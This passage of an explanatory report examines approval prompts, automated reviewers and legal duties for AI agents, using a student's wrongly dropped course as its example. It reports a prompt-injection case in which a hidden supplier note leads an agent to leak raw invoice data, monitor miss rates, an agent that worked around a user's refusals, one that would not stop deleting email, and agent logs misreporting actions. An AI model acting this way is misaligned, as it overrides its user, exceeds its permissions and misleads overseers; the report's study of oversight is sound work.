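An adviser's low rejection rate may mean that she is careless or that the agent makes few mistakes. The World Economic Forum suggests regular exercises using cases with known answers, which can show which explanation is right. If a university slips 20 faulty requests into an adviser's queue and she stops nine, it knows that she catches about 45% of such errors. The playbook also recommends rotating approvers and keeping checkpoints few enough for people to review them properly.

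IMDA also advises that approval requests should be short, make the risk clear and leave out long logs. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the reviewer to write a justification. If no approver is available, or the agent attempts something that no policy covers, the system should refuse by default.

All of this assumes an organisation that can train and audit its staff. When a student uses her own browser agent, nobody will measure how quickly she approves its requests.

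### Rules for agents that users bring

One way to reach such agents is to regulate what users see on the screen. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, compare this with laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They examined 22 agent systems and found six features that a regulator could require:

- a visible record of the agent's plans and actions;
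- controls to pause the agent or take over from it;
- a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as a bank's;
- rules that the user can write about when the agent must ask;
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit;
- a display showing whether the agent is working in an isolated environment, known as a sandbox, and whether that isolation is holding.

A regulator could check for these features in any consumer agent, whether or not a university has a contract with the agent's provider. For example, requiring editable memory would address the complaint that users of OpenAI's Dots can't inspect individual memories.

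Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a user in watch mode may look at the screen without paying attention, and that the agent might nudge her towards approval or misread a vague rule. They recommend testing the features on users, because a well-meant requirement can backfire, and starting with those that companies have the least commercial reason to offer. For instance, few companies tell users whether a sandbox is working.

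The proposal ensures that users can set approval rules but does not specify what those rules should be. A provider could comply by offering settings that allow every action unless the student changes them. A law of this kind would therefore also need safe defaults, especially for actions, such as dropping a course, that a student may not think to restrict until the agent has taken them.

### Weighing the cost of a question

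Approval prompts take users' time, so some actions aren't worth asking about. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent ask a question only when the answer should improve the outcome enough to outweigh the burden on the user. Across tasks that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, their agents asked questions to clarify requests, and users can more easily accept an approval prompt without thinking than answer a clarifying question that way.

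A simple rule for approvals, offered as an illustration, takes account of that weakness. Ask when

*d* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

where

- *p* is the chance that the user doesn't want the action;
- *L* is the loss if the agent takes an unwanted action;
- *r* is the share of the loss that someone can recover afterwards;
- *d* is the chance that the person notices the error when asked;
- *c* is the cost of asking.

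Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). A prompt removes only the fraction *d* of this loss, because the person misses the other errors. Here *r* is a share rather than a yes or no, following work such as *POLAR* (2026), which scores reversibility by degree.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the student doesn't want a course dropped, an unwanted drop would cost her $2,000 in aid and extra tuition, and she could recover a fifth of that. If she catches 45% of errors, asking is worth

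0.45 × 0.05 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $36.

The inputs are invented, though 45% is within the range of results in Yan's experiment on permission prompts. The same calculation for a calendar reminder, where the loss is $1 and 95% of it is recoverable, gives about a tenth of a cent.

If a prompt takes a dollar's worth of the student's attention, then under the rule the agent should clearly ask about the drop but not about the reminder. Precise numbers hardly matter in such cases, because asking about the drop would still be worthwhile if the agent were wrong only once in 700 times. But *r* depends on the circumstances as well as the type of action. If the course has plenty of free seats and she could recover 95% of the loss, asking about the same drop is worth only $2.25.

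The rule is little help with actions in between. If an email to the adviser has a 10% chance of being unwanted, and an unwanted email would cause a $20 loss that can't be recovered, a prompt is worth 90 cents. Because every input is a guess, that is too close to a dollar to show whether the agent should ask.

### What the rule leaves out

The $20 counts only the student's embarrassment, not the adviser's time reading an unnecessary email. Adding other people's losses to *L* would correct the total, but the person who sees the prompt may not notice those losses or care about them. It therefore makes sense to identify actions that affect others separately, as Yan does by labelling whether a tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

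The rule also doesn't account for rights. If an agent is 99% sure that a student would let her university send a transcript to an employer, and expects a loss of $5 if it is wrong, it would never ask her under this rule. FERPA would still require her signed consent. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) handles this by separating what an agent may do from how certain it is of what the user wants. An answer can make the agent more certain, but only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change what it may do.

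Finally, the rule counts the burden of each prompt as if it were the only one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less so. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions, chosen by a risk score. The result depends on Turan's assumption about how people tire, but some evidence from real reviewers fits it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing agents' code approved more of it over time while commenting 28% less. This looks more like habit than growing trust, although some of the decline may have been reasonable.

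Suppose frequent, trivial calendar prompts lower the student's chance of catching an error from 45% to 15%. Asking her before dropping the course is then worth $12 instead of $36, so she loses $24 of protection, and the calendar prompts also take up her time. She may also stop reading prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports, and in 80 of them the user had chosen a mode that approves everything.

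Several agents can also compete for the same person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, proved that no method of ranking questions that considers each agent separately is always best, because each question delays the others. In their simulations, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. Their model assumes the person always answers correctly, so it accounts for delay and interruption but not fatigue.

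### Sorting the timetable agent's actions

The four tests and the cost rule together suggest the following defaults for the timetable agent:

| Default | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Read the degree audit, search for open sections, compare timetables | Nothing changes, and the student has already agreed to share the audit |
| Act and report | Save a draft timetable, add deadlines to her calendar | She can easily undo these herself |
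| Ask | Drop, add or swap a course; join a waiting list that enrols her automatically; email her adviser | These can affect her money, her graduation or other people |
| Never | Sign a declaration for her, give an adviser's approval, take a placement test | Only the person concerned can do these |

Software should check the "never" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and send everything else to a person, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends. That way, the software asks a person about any action nobody anticipated.

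The student could adjust some defaults. If she often writes to her adviser, she might let the agent send routine enrolment questions without her approval and report them afterwards. The university could reasonably refuse to let her give its own agent the same freedom to drop courses, but still allow her to add stricter rules.

The wording and timing of the prompt matter as much as the category. "Allow course drop?" gives her very little information. A better prompt would show the course she would leave, the one she would join, whether it has a seat, and her credits before and after the swap. The agent would have to check for a seat before writing this prompt, and in the original case it would have found none, so there would have been no swap to approve. It could then have asked whether to email her adviser and kept looking for other sections while it waited for her answer.

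### Student, teacher or system

The table assumes that the student is the right person to ask. In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) offer a method for examining that assumption, the Agency Allocation Framework. It has five steps, which apply to the dropped course as follows:

1. Specify the decision: whether to drop a current course to make room for a required one.
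2. Identify who can choose, veto or override. The student chooses, the enrolment system can block the request, and some universities also require an adviser's agreement.
3. Describe how the options appear. A large "approve" button with no mention of a summer course steers her towards the swap.
4. State what counts as evidence and who answers for mistakes. A log can show that she clicked, but not that she understood the effect on her aid.
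5. Set the period over which to judge the result. A timetable that looks good this week may delay her graduation by a year.

The framework shows who holds authority but doesn't settle who should hold it. Borchers and colleagues tried it on hints in tutoring software. They left course choice and bargaining between students, families and staff for later work.

A reasonable way to divide decisions about the timetable is by what each party knows and has at stake. The student should choose her courses, because she will live with the degree. Instructors should decide whether an agent may help with an assignment, because they know what it is for. Software should enforce limits that need no judgement, such as prerequisites and the number of free seats.

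Borchers and colleagues also give a reason to ask that the cost rule doesn't cover. Students who always accept a recommended path may get less practice in planning and weighing alternatives, so in education a question can be worth asking even if the agent already has the answer. This doesn't justify asking about everything. In an online Python course they discuss, learners given more choice and information were more motivated but didn't get better results, which the researchers who ran it attributed to the burden of making decisions. A university might have the agent search for sections, then ask students to choose between two or three complete timetables with the trade-offs shown.

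### When the student, parent and adviser disagree

Suppose the 19-year-old wants to drop chemistry. Her mother, who pays the tuition, wants her to keep it, and her adviser thinks dropping it is unwise. The student should decide. Her mother can stop paying but can't veto the decision, and the adviser's agreement is needed only if the university requires it. The agent can show the student the adviser's concern before she confirms. It shouldn't tell her mother about the plan unless the student wants it to.

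If a student needs the adviser's agreement, for example to take more credits than the normal limit, both of them have to approve, and neither can approve for the other. An agent with access to both accounts must not treat the student's approval as the adviser's.

If a school requires a parent's signature for a 15-year-old's course choice, the pupil can propose a course and the agent can prepare the form, but the change should wait for the parent's approval. If two parents disagree, the agent shouldn't ask only the parent more likely to agree. The school has to settle the disagreement under its own rules and any court order.

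Leaving things as they are is usually the safest response to a disagreement, but waiting can cause harm. If registration closes at midnight and the adviser is on holiday, the student could lose her place because the system refuses by default. The university can prepare by naming a substitute approver, setting a time limit for replies and, where possible, holding the place until someone answers.

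## Whether approval prompts protect users

An approval prompt could have let the student in the timetable case keep her course, but only if it appeared before the drop, contained what she needed to know and got her attention, and if the agent then obeyed her refusal. Companies often say that an agent that asks first has a "human in the loop", and offer this as a reason to think its actions are safe. Experiments and usage data from 2026 show how far this is true.

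### How people answer prompts

Most of the usage data comes from agents that write software, because programmers adopted agents early. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do refuse requests when the details seem worth reading.

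Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have completed 750 sessions use it in more than 40%.

The usual explanation is approval fatigue, the gradual loss of attention that Turan simulated. To measure it in real people, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

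The testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to justify replacing prompts with an automated check. But the refusal rate is so low that these problems probably don't fully explain it.

Many programmers also say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate. One interviewee complained that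 having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but their answers show that they pay closer attention to some requests than others. More than three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A student might likewise click through calendar prompts but stop at one that made clear her degree was at stake.

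### Mistakes that look like success

People often miss an agent's errors even when checking its work is their main job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made a test fail, but they often missed faults the tests didn't catch and remained confident that the work was right. The dropped course is this kind of error, because the enrolment system would have reported a successful change.

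An agent's account of its own work can also mislead users. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who believed a food-ordering agent's log, which listed three items added to the basket when the basket held only two. The researchers later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a reason not to judge a display by how much users like it.

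### Rules set in advance

Standing rules should reduce the number of prompts. They might also lead to better decisions, since people write them when no agent is waiting for an answer. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport. The tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading the user's private messages.

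One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed the actions it judged to fit the request and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
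|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

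The rules did little because participants seldom used them to allow or block actions outright. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

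The clearest example is private information, where every action was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed. In the group asked to approve each action, 12 of 34 agreed to the same request.

It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved more. Those who chose "never" for a category received no prompts in it, so the people who did receive them were probably more permissive. That could raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why more overreach got through in total. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a design protects the user.

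Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. In the group that approved each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, which many travellers would welcome. The blocking rates therefore measure how strictly people held the assistant to its task, which isn't quite the same as how many mistakes they made. The study put no one's real money or messages at risk, and it lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show how people maintain rules over months. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, though the original randomized sample showed the same pattern.

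The result matters for the timetable agent because its suggested defaults put every course change under "ask". An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so the protection depends on how well the student answers later. A narrower rule, such as "never leave me with fewer than 12 credits", would settle the most harmful case in advance. Yan suggests that software could propose narrow rules based on a user's past decisions, for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues caution that past approvals alone shouldn't count as a preference, because someone who has clicked "allow" many times may have been tired or in a hurry.

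### A prompt that states the consequence

A better prompt might help users who stop to read it. In 31 of the 290 file-damage reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompts gave users too little information, often because they showed a command without its effect on the files. But even a prompt that accurately describes the next step can fail to reveal a problem that began earlier.

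*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so she cannot tell from the request that it breaks her instruction.

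Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, puts four things on the approval screen:

1. The user's original instruction, word for word.
2. The exact file, tool and recipient, taken from a separate record of what the agent did rather than from the agent's description.
3. One statement of the combined effect: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would pass them to the auditor.
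4. Links to the recorded steps that support the statement, so that the user can check it.

The screen doesn't label the action a violation. The user has to compare the effect with her instruction and decide.

The same problem could arise with a scholarship application. A student tells her agent to send the fund her grades and nothing else, but the agent builds the application from her whole student file, including a note about extra time in exams. An ordinary approval prompt would show only that the agent was about to send "application.pdf" to the fund. The ledger would also show that the agent had used information about her disability accommodations to make the file.

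#### The experiment

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
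| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The consequence screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half compared with the ordinary prompt, but most of that improvement came from giving people more information. The log listed the same facts as the consequence screen in chronological order. After adjustment, the consequence screen did 7.9 points better than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Organising the facts around the consequence may therefore help, but this is unproven.

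People took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with the ordinary prompt, though less time than with the log. They also refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, compared with 8.3% with the ordinary prompt. Such a screen suits a few serious actions. If the same rates applied to the course drop in the earlier cost example, the consequence screen would be worth about $61, compared with $36 for the ordinary prompt, and would take 17 seconds longer to read.

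When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the screen and 7 of 30 with the log. A single sentence may compress a long chain of steps too much.

Half the requests were unsafe, which also makes the experiment easier than real life, because people look harder when they keep finding problems. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones. That difference may partly explain why Anthropic's testers refused so much less often, although their prompts also showed technical commands rather than plain descriptions. A student whose agent is nearly always right would be in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

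#### Where the statement comes from

The consequence screen is only as good as the software that writes the statement. In the experiment the statements were correct, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one. In the full system, a monitor records what the agent reads and writes, and traces where each file's contents came from. If the agent writes a file *z* using the items *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the monitor applies the rule

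*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*₁) ∪ *L*(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₖ)

where *L* is the set of sources behind an item. The new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it, even if the agent used only part of the material. This is more precise than the path rule described earlier, which would pause an email because of anything the agent had read beforehand.

Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the action's effect with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means part of the record is missing.

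In a separate test without participants, Hossain and colleagues ran the monitor on 120 situations in which the next step would break the user's instruction. It detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 harmless situations, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. The researchers then used the monitor with agents built on two small AI models, blocking any step it labelled a violation or "unknown". Unsafe actions went ahead in 13 of 240 attacked runs, down from 110 without blocking. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206 of 240.

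When the monitor had an incomplete record, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. That is a serious limitation for a student's own agent, which might read an audit in the university's system, draft a document in a second service and send it from a private email account. The university would see only the first step. The agent's provider might see all three, but the student would then depend on the provider to run the monitor.

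### Automated review

If people tire of prompts, a second AI model can review the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Actions that only read information, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without review. A quick filter checks everything else and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the action and makes the final decision. When the reviewer blocks something, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user how to proceed.

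The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Its instructions are to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't permit the agent to delete them in bulk.

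This approach works well on obvious dangers. In the study with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It is weaker on subtler cases. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It could make the same mistake with the timetable agent, because "arrange a timetable that lets me graduate in May" sounds much like permission to drop a course.

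Automated review reduces interruptions. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer in Cursor, a programming tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted. These figures don't count the harmful actions the reviewer missed, so they are better evidence of convenience than of safety.

The model in Yan's experiment only chose which actions to send to the participant for approval and blocked none itself. It sent all seven overreach actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time. A stricter model that blocked every questionable action would have stopped all seven, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. Software can be very good at detecting questionable actions without being able to determine which ones the user wants.

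Users may also not know which kind of review they have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June. The commercial agents tended either to prompt users frequently or to make automated decisions that users could neither see nor control. When set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without prompting the user, apparently because it treated the request as permission. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without prompting the user, although the ordinary chat mode needed approval for that.

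Companies change these products often, and both may work differently now. In October Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps, which at least makes its use explicit. None of the 21 research proposals fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

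### Whether a human in the loop makes an action safe

A person's approval does not guarantee that an action is safe. In Yan's standing-rules group, a person had approved about 90% of the overreach that went ahead, and in Anthropic's study most people approved a command that was clearly dangerous. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated reviewer's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, so the human check contributed almost nothing there.

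A refusal doesn't guarantee safety either. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals an agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. That can be harmless, or even helpful, but a person who refuses one step may mean to reject more than that step, and few prompts let them say so. If the student refuses to let the agent drop her course, she probably doesn't want it to email the registrar and request the drop instead.

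The best defence of human oversight is that approving individual actions makes poor use of a person's judgement, and that its failures don't discredit other kinds of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the result. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The company concludes that people don't need to approve every action if they are "in a position to intervene when it matters". *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that users oversee changes to the terms on which they delegated a task instead of each step.

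The reply is also consistent with the high rejection rate for plans. A plan gives users something to think about, and they know things that no reviewer model can find in the record, such as whether they would stay at university another term to keep a course they love.

This is a good argument for changing what people review, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence against single prompts. People may reject a harmless plan as a matter of taste. Experienced users may interrupt more because they monitor more closely, or because they attempt harder tasks where more goes wrong. The data on interruptions also come from programmers sitting at their computers. A personal agent works while its user is in class or asleep, and it can drop a course in a second. Summer Yue was paying attention when her agent was deleting email, but she still couldn't stop it from her phone.

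To intervene, a student needs time as well as information. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A countdown of seconds would be useless for a course drop if the student is away from her screen, so the agent should wait for her answer. The fuller prompt proposed earlier shows the whole swap, so she can judge a small plan rather than a single click. If the enrolment system also enforces the 12-credit limit, the prompt is needed only for what the limit can't check, mainly whether she wants the change.

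None of the experiments tested students choosing courses, parents signing forms or school staff handling records, and none set out to study children. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed eight students about their everyday use of AI, and some described accepting its work without much checking when they were busy or rushed. Students might be more careful with their own enrolment, where the consequences are real, than volunteers are with an invented auditor, but months of correct suggestions might make them less careful.

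Before relying on approval prompts, a university could test them in a mock enrolment system. Volunteers would review a set of mostly sensible changes that included one unwanted course drop. Some would see an ordinary prompt, and others would see one that showed the effect on credits and aid. The university would need more than 400 volunteers for each version to detect a difference as small as the eight points between the log and the consequence screen. It should also count the sensible changes that students wrongly refuse, because a prompt that frightens them out of a course they need also does harm.

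## What an agent owes the user when it acts

Even a well-designed approval prompt leaves most of the decisions to the agent. A student may approve a course swap after reading three lines of text, without seeing which sections the agent passed over or whether a cheaper option existed. People who hire human agents have the same problem, so the law gives those agents duties as well as powers. For example, a lawyer with authority to settle a case must still settle it in the client's interest.

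### Where the duties come from

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a human agent must follow lawful instructions, act loyally for the principal's benefit, take reasonable care and protect confidential information. The agent must also pass on facts the principal would want to know and account for money and property. The principal can withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, applied part of this tradition to technology companies in 2016. Clients tell doctors and lawyers private things and can't easily check what happens to the information. Balkin argued that people depend on online companies in a similar way, and called the companies "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first in a particular matter. Balkin proposed duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though weaker than a doctor's. A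 social network could still show advertisements, but it couldn't use what it knew about people to betray their trust.

An AI agent can do more harm than a social network because it acts on the information it has. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, proposes fiduciary duties for both the companies that train an agent's model and those that offer the agent to users, especially in high-stakes settings. These companies would have to serve the user's best interests within the delegated task, "free from undisclosed conflicts of interest".

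### Seven duties

#### Follow the instruction and its purpose

An agent should interpret a user's request in light of what the user evidently wants, and act accordingly. Suppose a student tells her agent to cancel her subscriptions because she needs to save money. One is a textbook rental with $20 left to pay and a $60 fee for ending it early. Cancelling it would follow her instruction literally but cost her an extra $40, so the agent should keep the rental and explain why.

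The user's purpose helps the agent interpret an instruction but doesn't replace it. If a student asks for an 8 a.m. section and the agent has noticed that she often misses morning classes, it can mention this, but it should then enrol her in the section she chose.

#### Serve the user rather than the company

Loyalty means putting the user's interests in the task ahead of those of the provider, the deployer and anyone who pays them. Suppose a student asks for the cheapest laptop that runs her engineering software. The agent recommends a $900 model whose maker pays the provider a commission, although a $750 model would do. The recommendation is disloyal even if the $900 laptop is good. Under the Restatement, an agent may take such a commission only if the principal agrees after learning the important facts. A sentence deep in the terms of service would be poor evidence that the student knew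 those facts and agreed.

*AI and consumer markets*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the concern that companies might design agents to steer users towards outcomes that suit the business, or have a commercial incentive to do so. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) compares agents with recommendation algorithms. Those algorithms gave platforms control over what people see, and agents could extend that control to what people do. But Goodman also thinks that independent agents could help people avoid manipulative designs and find better deals.

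An agent's loyalty to the user includes disclosure. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says, for example, that a service whose agent recommends the cheapest deals should make clear how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers.

#### Take care

An agent should work with the competence and diligence that the task normally requires. The Restatement sets a higher standard for people who claim special skill. By analogy, a product sold as an academic adviser should apply the rules on full-time study without being asked.

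Suppose a scholarship closes at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, and an agent submits a California student's application at 10 p.m. Pacific time. The application is an hour late, and a careful assistant would have checked the time zone. But care doesn't require perfection, and if the fund had published the wrong deadline, the agent could reasonably have relied on it.

#### Keep confidences

An agent should use what it learns only for the user's task. If a student mentions that she is being treated for depression and asks for help getting an extension, the agent's email should say that she has a medical reason and leave out the diagnosis. The provider shouldn't use the conversation to advertise therapy to her.

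A human agent's duty of confidentiality continues after the job ends, so an AI agent's provider shouldn't be free to use a user's confidential information after she closes her account. This duty matters most when a student uses her own agent rather than her school's, because FERPA doesn't restrict what that agent's provider does with her records.

#### Say what is about to happen and what it will cost

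A human agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal what she would want to know, including facts the agent should have discovered. If a student asks an AI agent to move her to a laboratory section that requires a $140 kit, the agent should tell her about the kit before it makes the change, even if the price appears on a different page. It should also keep the message short, since she could easily miss the kit in a two-page list of minor differences.

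#### Stop when told

The user can end the agent's authority whenever she likes, and the agent must then stop. Under the Restatement, a principal can end that authority even after promising not to, although she may have to pay for breaking the promise. Summer Yue's email agent failed this duty in its simplest form.

Stopping is harder when a task is half finished. Suppose a patient asks her agent to move an appointment, and it has cancelled the old one but not yet booked the new one when she tells it to stop. Booking the new one would disobey her, but stopping silently would leave her believing she still had the old one. The agent should take no further step, tell her at once that she has no appointment, and ask what she wants.

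#### Report what was done

An agent should report its results accurately, including failures and guesses. Suppose it applies for 12 summer jobs for a student. One website rejects her CV, and on another the agent guesses the date she can start. Telling her only "Applications sent" would be misleading, because it would hide two problems she could still correct. The agent's report should draw on the record of what it did rather than on the model's summary.

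### Who owes the duties

Software can't owe anybody anything. It has no money to pay damages, no licence to lose and, as Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes, no legal personality of its own. But someone can accept that software has no duties and still think its users need the protection that those duties provide. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Human agents have duties because they make choices in another person's affairs that she can't fully check.
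2. An AI agent makes choices in the same affairs, and its user often checks even less.
3. Her need for protection is the same whether a person or a program makes the choices.
4. She should therefore have equivalent protection when a program makes them.

This argument doesn't apply to every program. A scheduled bank transfer makes no choices, so the bank only has to carry it out correctly. The duties matter more as the software makes more of the choices.

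The companies behind an agent can hold duties to the user even if the software can't. A hospital, for example, is responsible for how it chooses and maintains its infusion pumps, although the pumps themselves have no obligations. Jones Walker, a law firm, discusses a paper by Gervais and Nay, who call AI systems phantom agents, "present in effect, absent as subjects of responsibility". They propose attributing the conduct of these systems to identifiable people or organisations, such as developers, deployers and users.

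Responsibility can be hard to assign when an agent takes many steps between the instruction and the result. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* explains that this gap has led some people to suggest treating the AI itself as a legal entity. That could leave an injured user worse off than she is now, because a company might direct her claim to software with no assets. The think tank interface prefers to shift responsibility to developers as users lose control. It cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is sufficiently autonomous. Similarly, a student who gives an agent a one-sentence instruction and goes to class has little control over the fifty clicks that follow.

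The duties can be divided between the two kinds of company like this:

| Duty | Provider's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the purpose | Test how the model interprets vague requests | Define which tasks the agent may do |
| Loyalty | Take no hidden payments for recommendations | Set no hidden goals that work against the user |
| Care | Test the agent on realistic tasks and fix known faults | Supply current rules and check the results |
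| Confidentiality | Limit storage, advertising and training | Limit which records the agent can open |
| Disclosure | Build clear notices into the product | Supply the fees and consequences to show in them |
| Stopping | Provide a stop control that works from any device | Cancel requests still waiting in its own systems |
| Reporting | Record each action and show the user | Keep the record and have staff answer questions |

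When a student brings her own agent, no organisation has deployed it for her, so the provider has to do as much of the deployer's part as it can. The provider can look up the university's fees, for example, but it can't cancel a request already in the university's queue.

Loyalty is the hardest duty to assign to a company. In 2019, the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal. They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company whose income depends on watching its users can't also put those users first. Yet investment advisers often work for companies with shareholders, and the law still requires them to act in their clients' interests. That comparison is more convincing for an agent that users pay for than for a free one funded by advertising, though the company behind a paid agent can also earn commissions.

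### The notice before the drop

In the timetable case, once the agent found the required course full, it should have left the student's enrolment alone and sent her a notice like this one, with invented courses and amounts:

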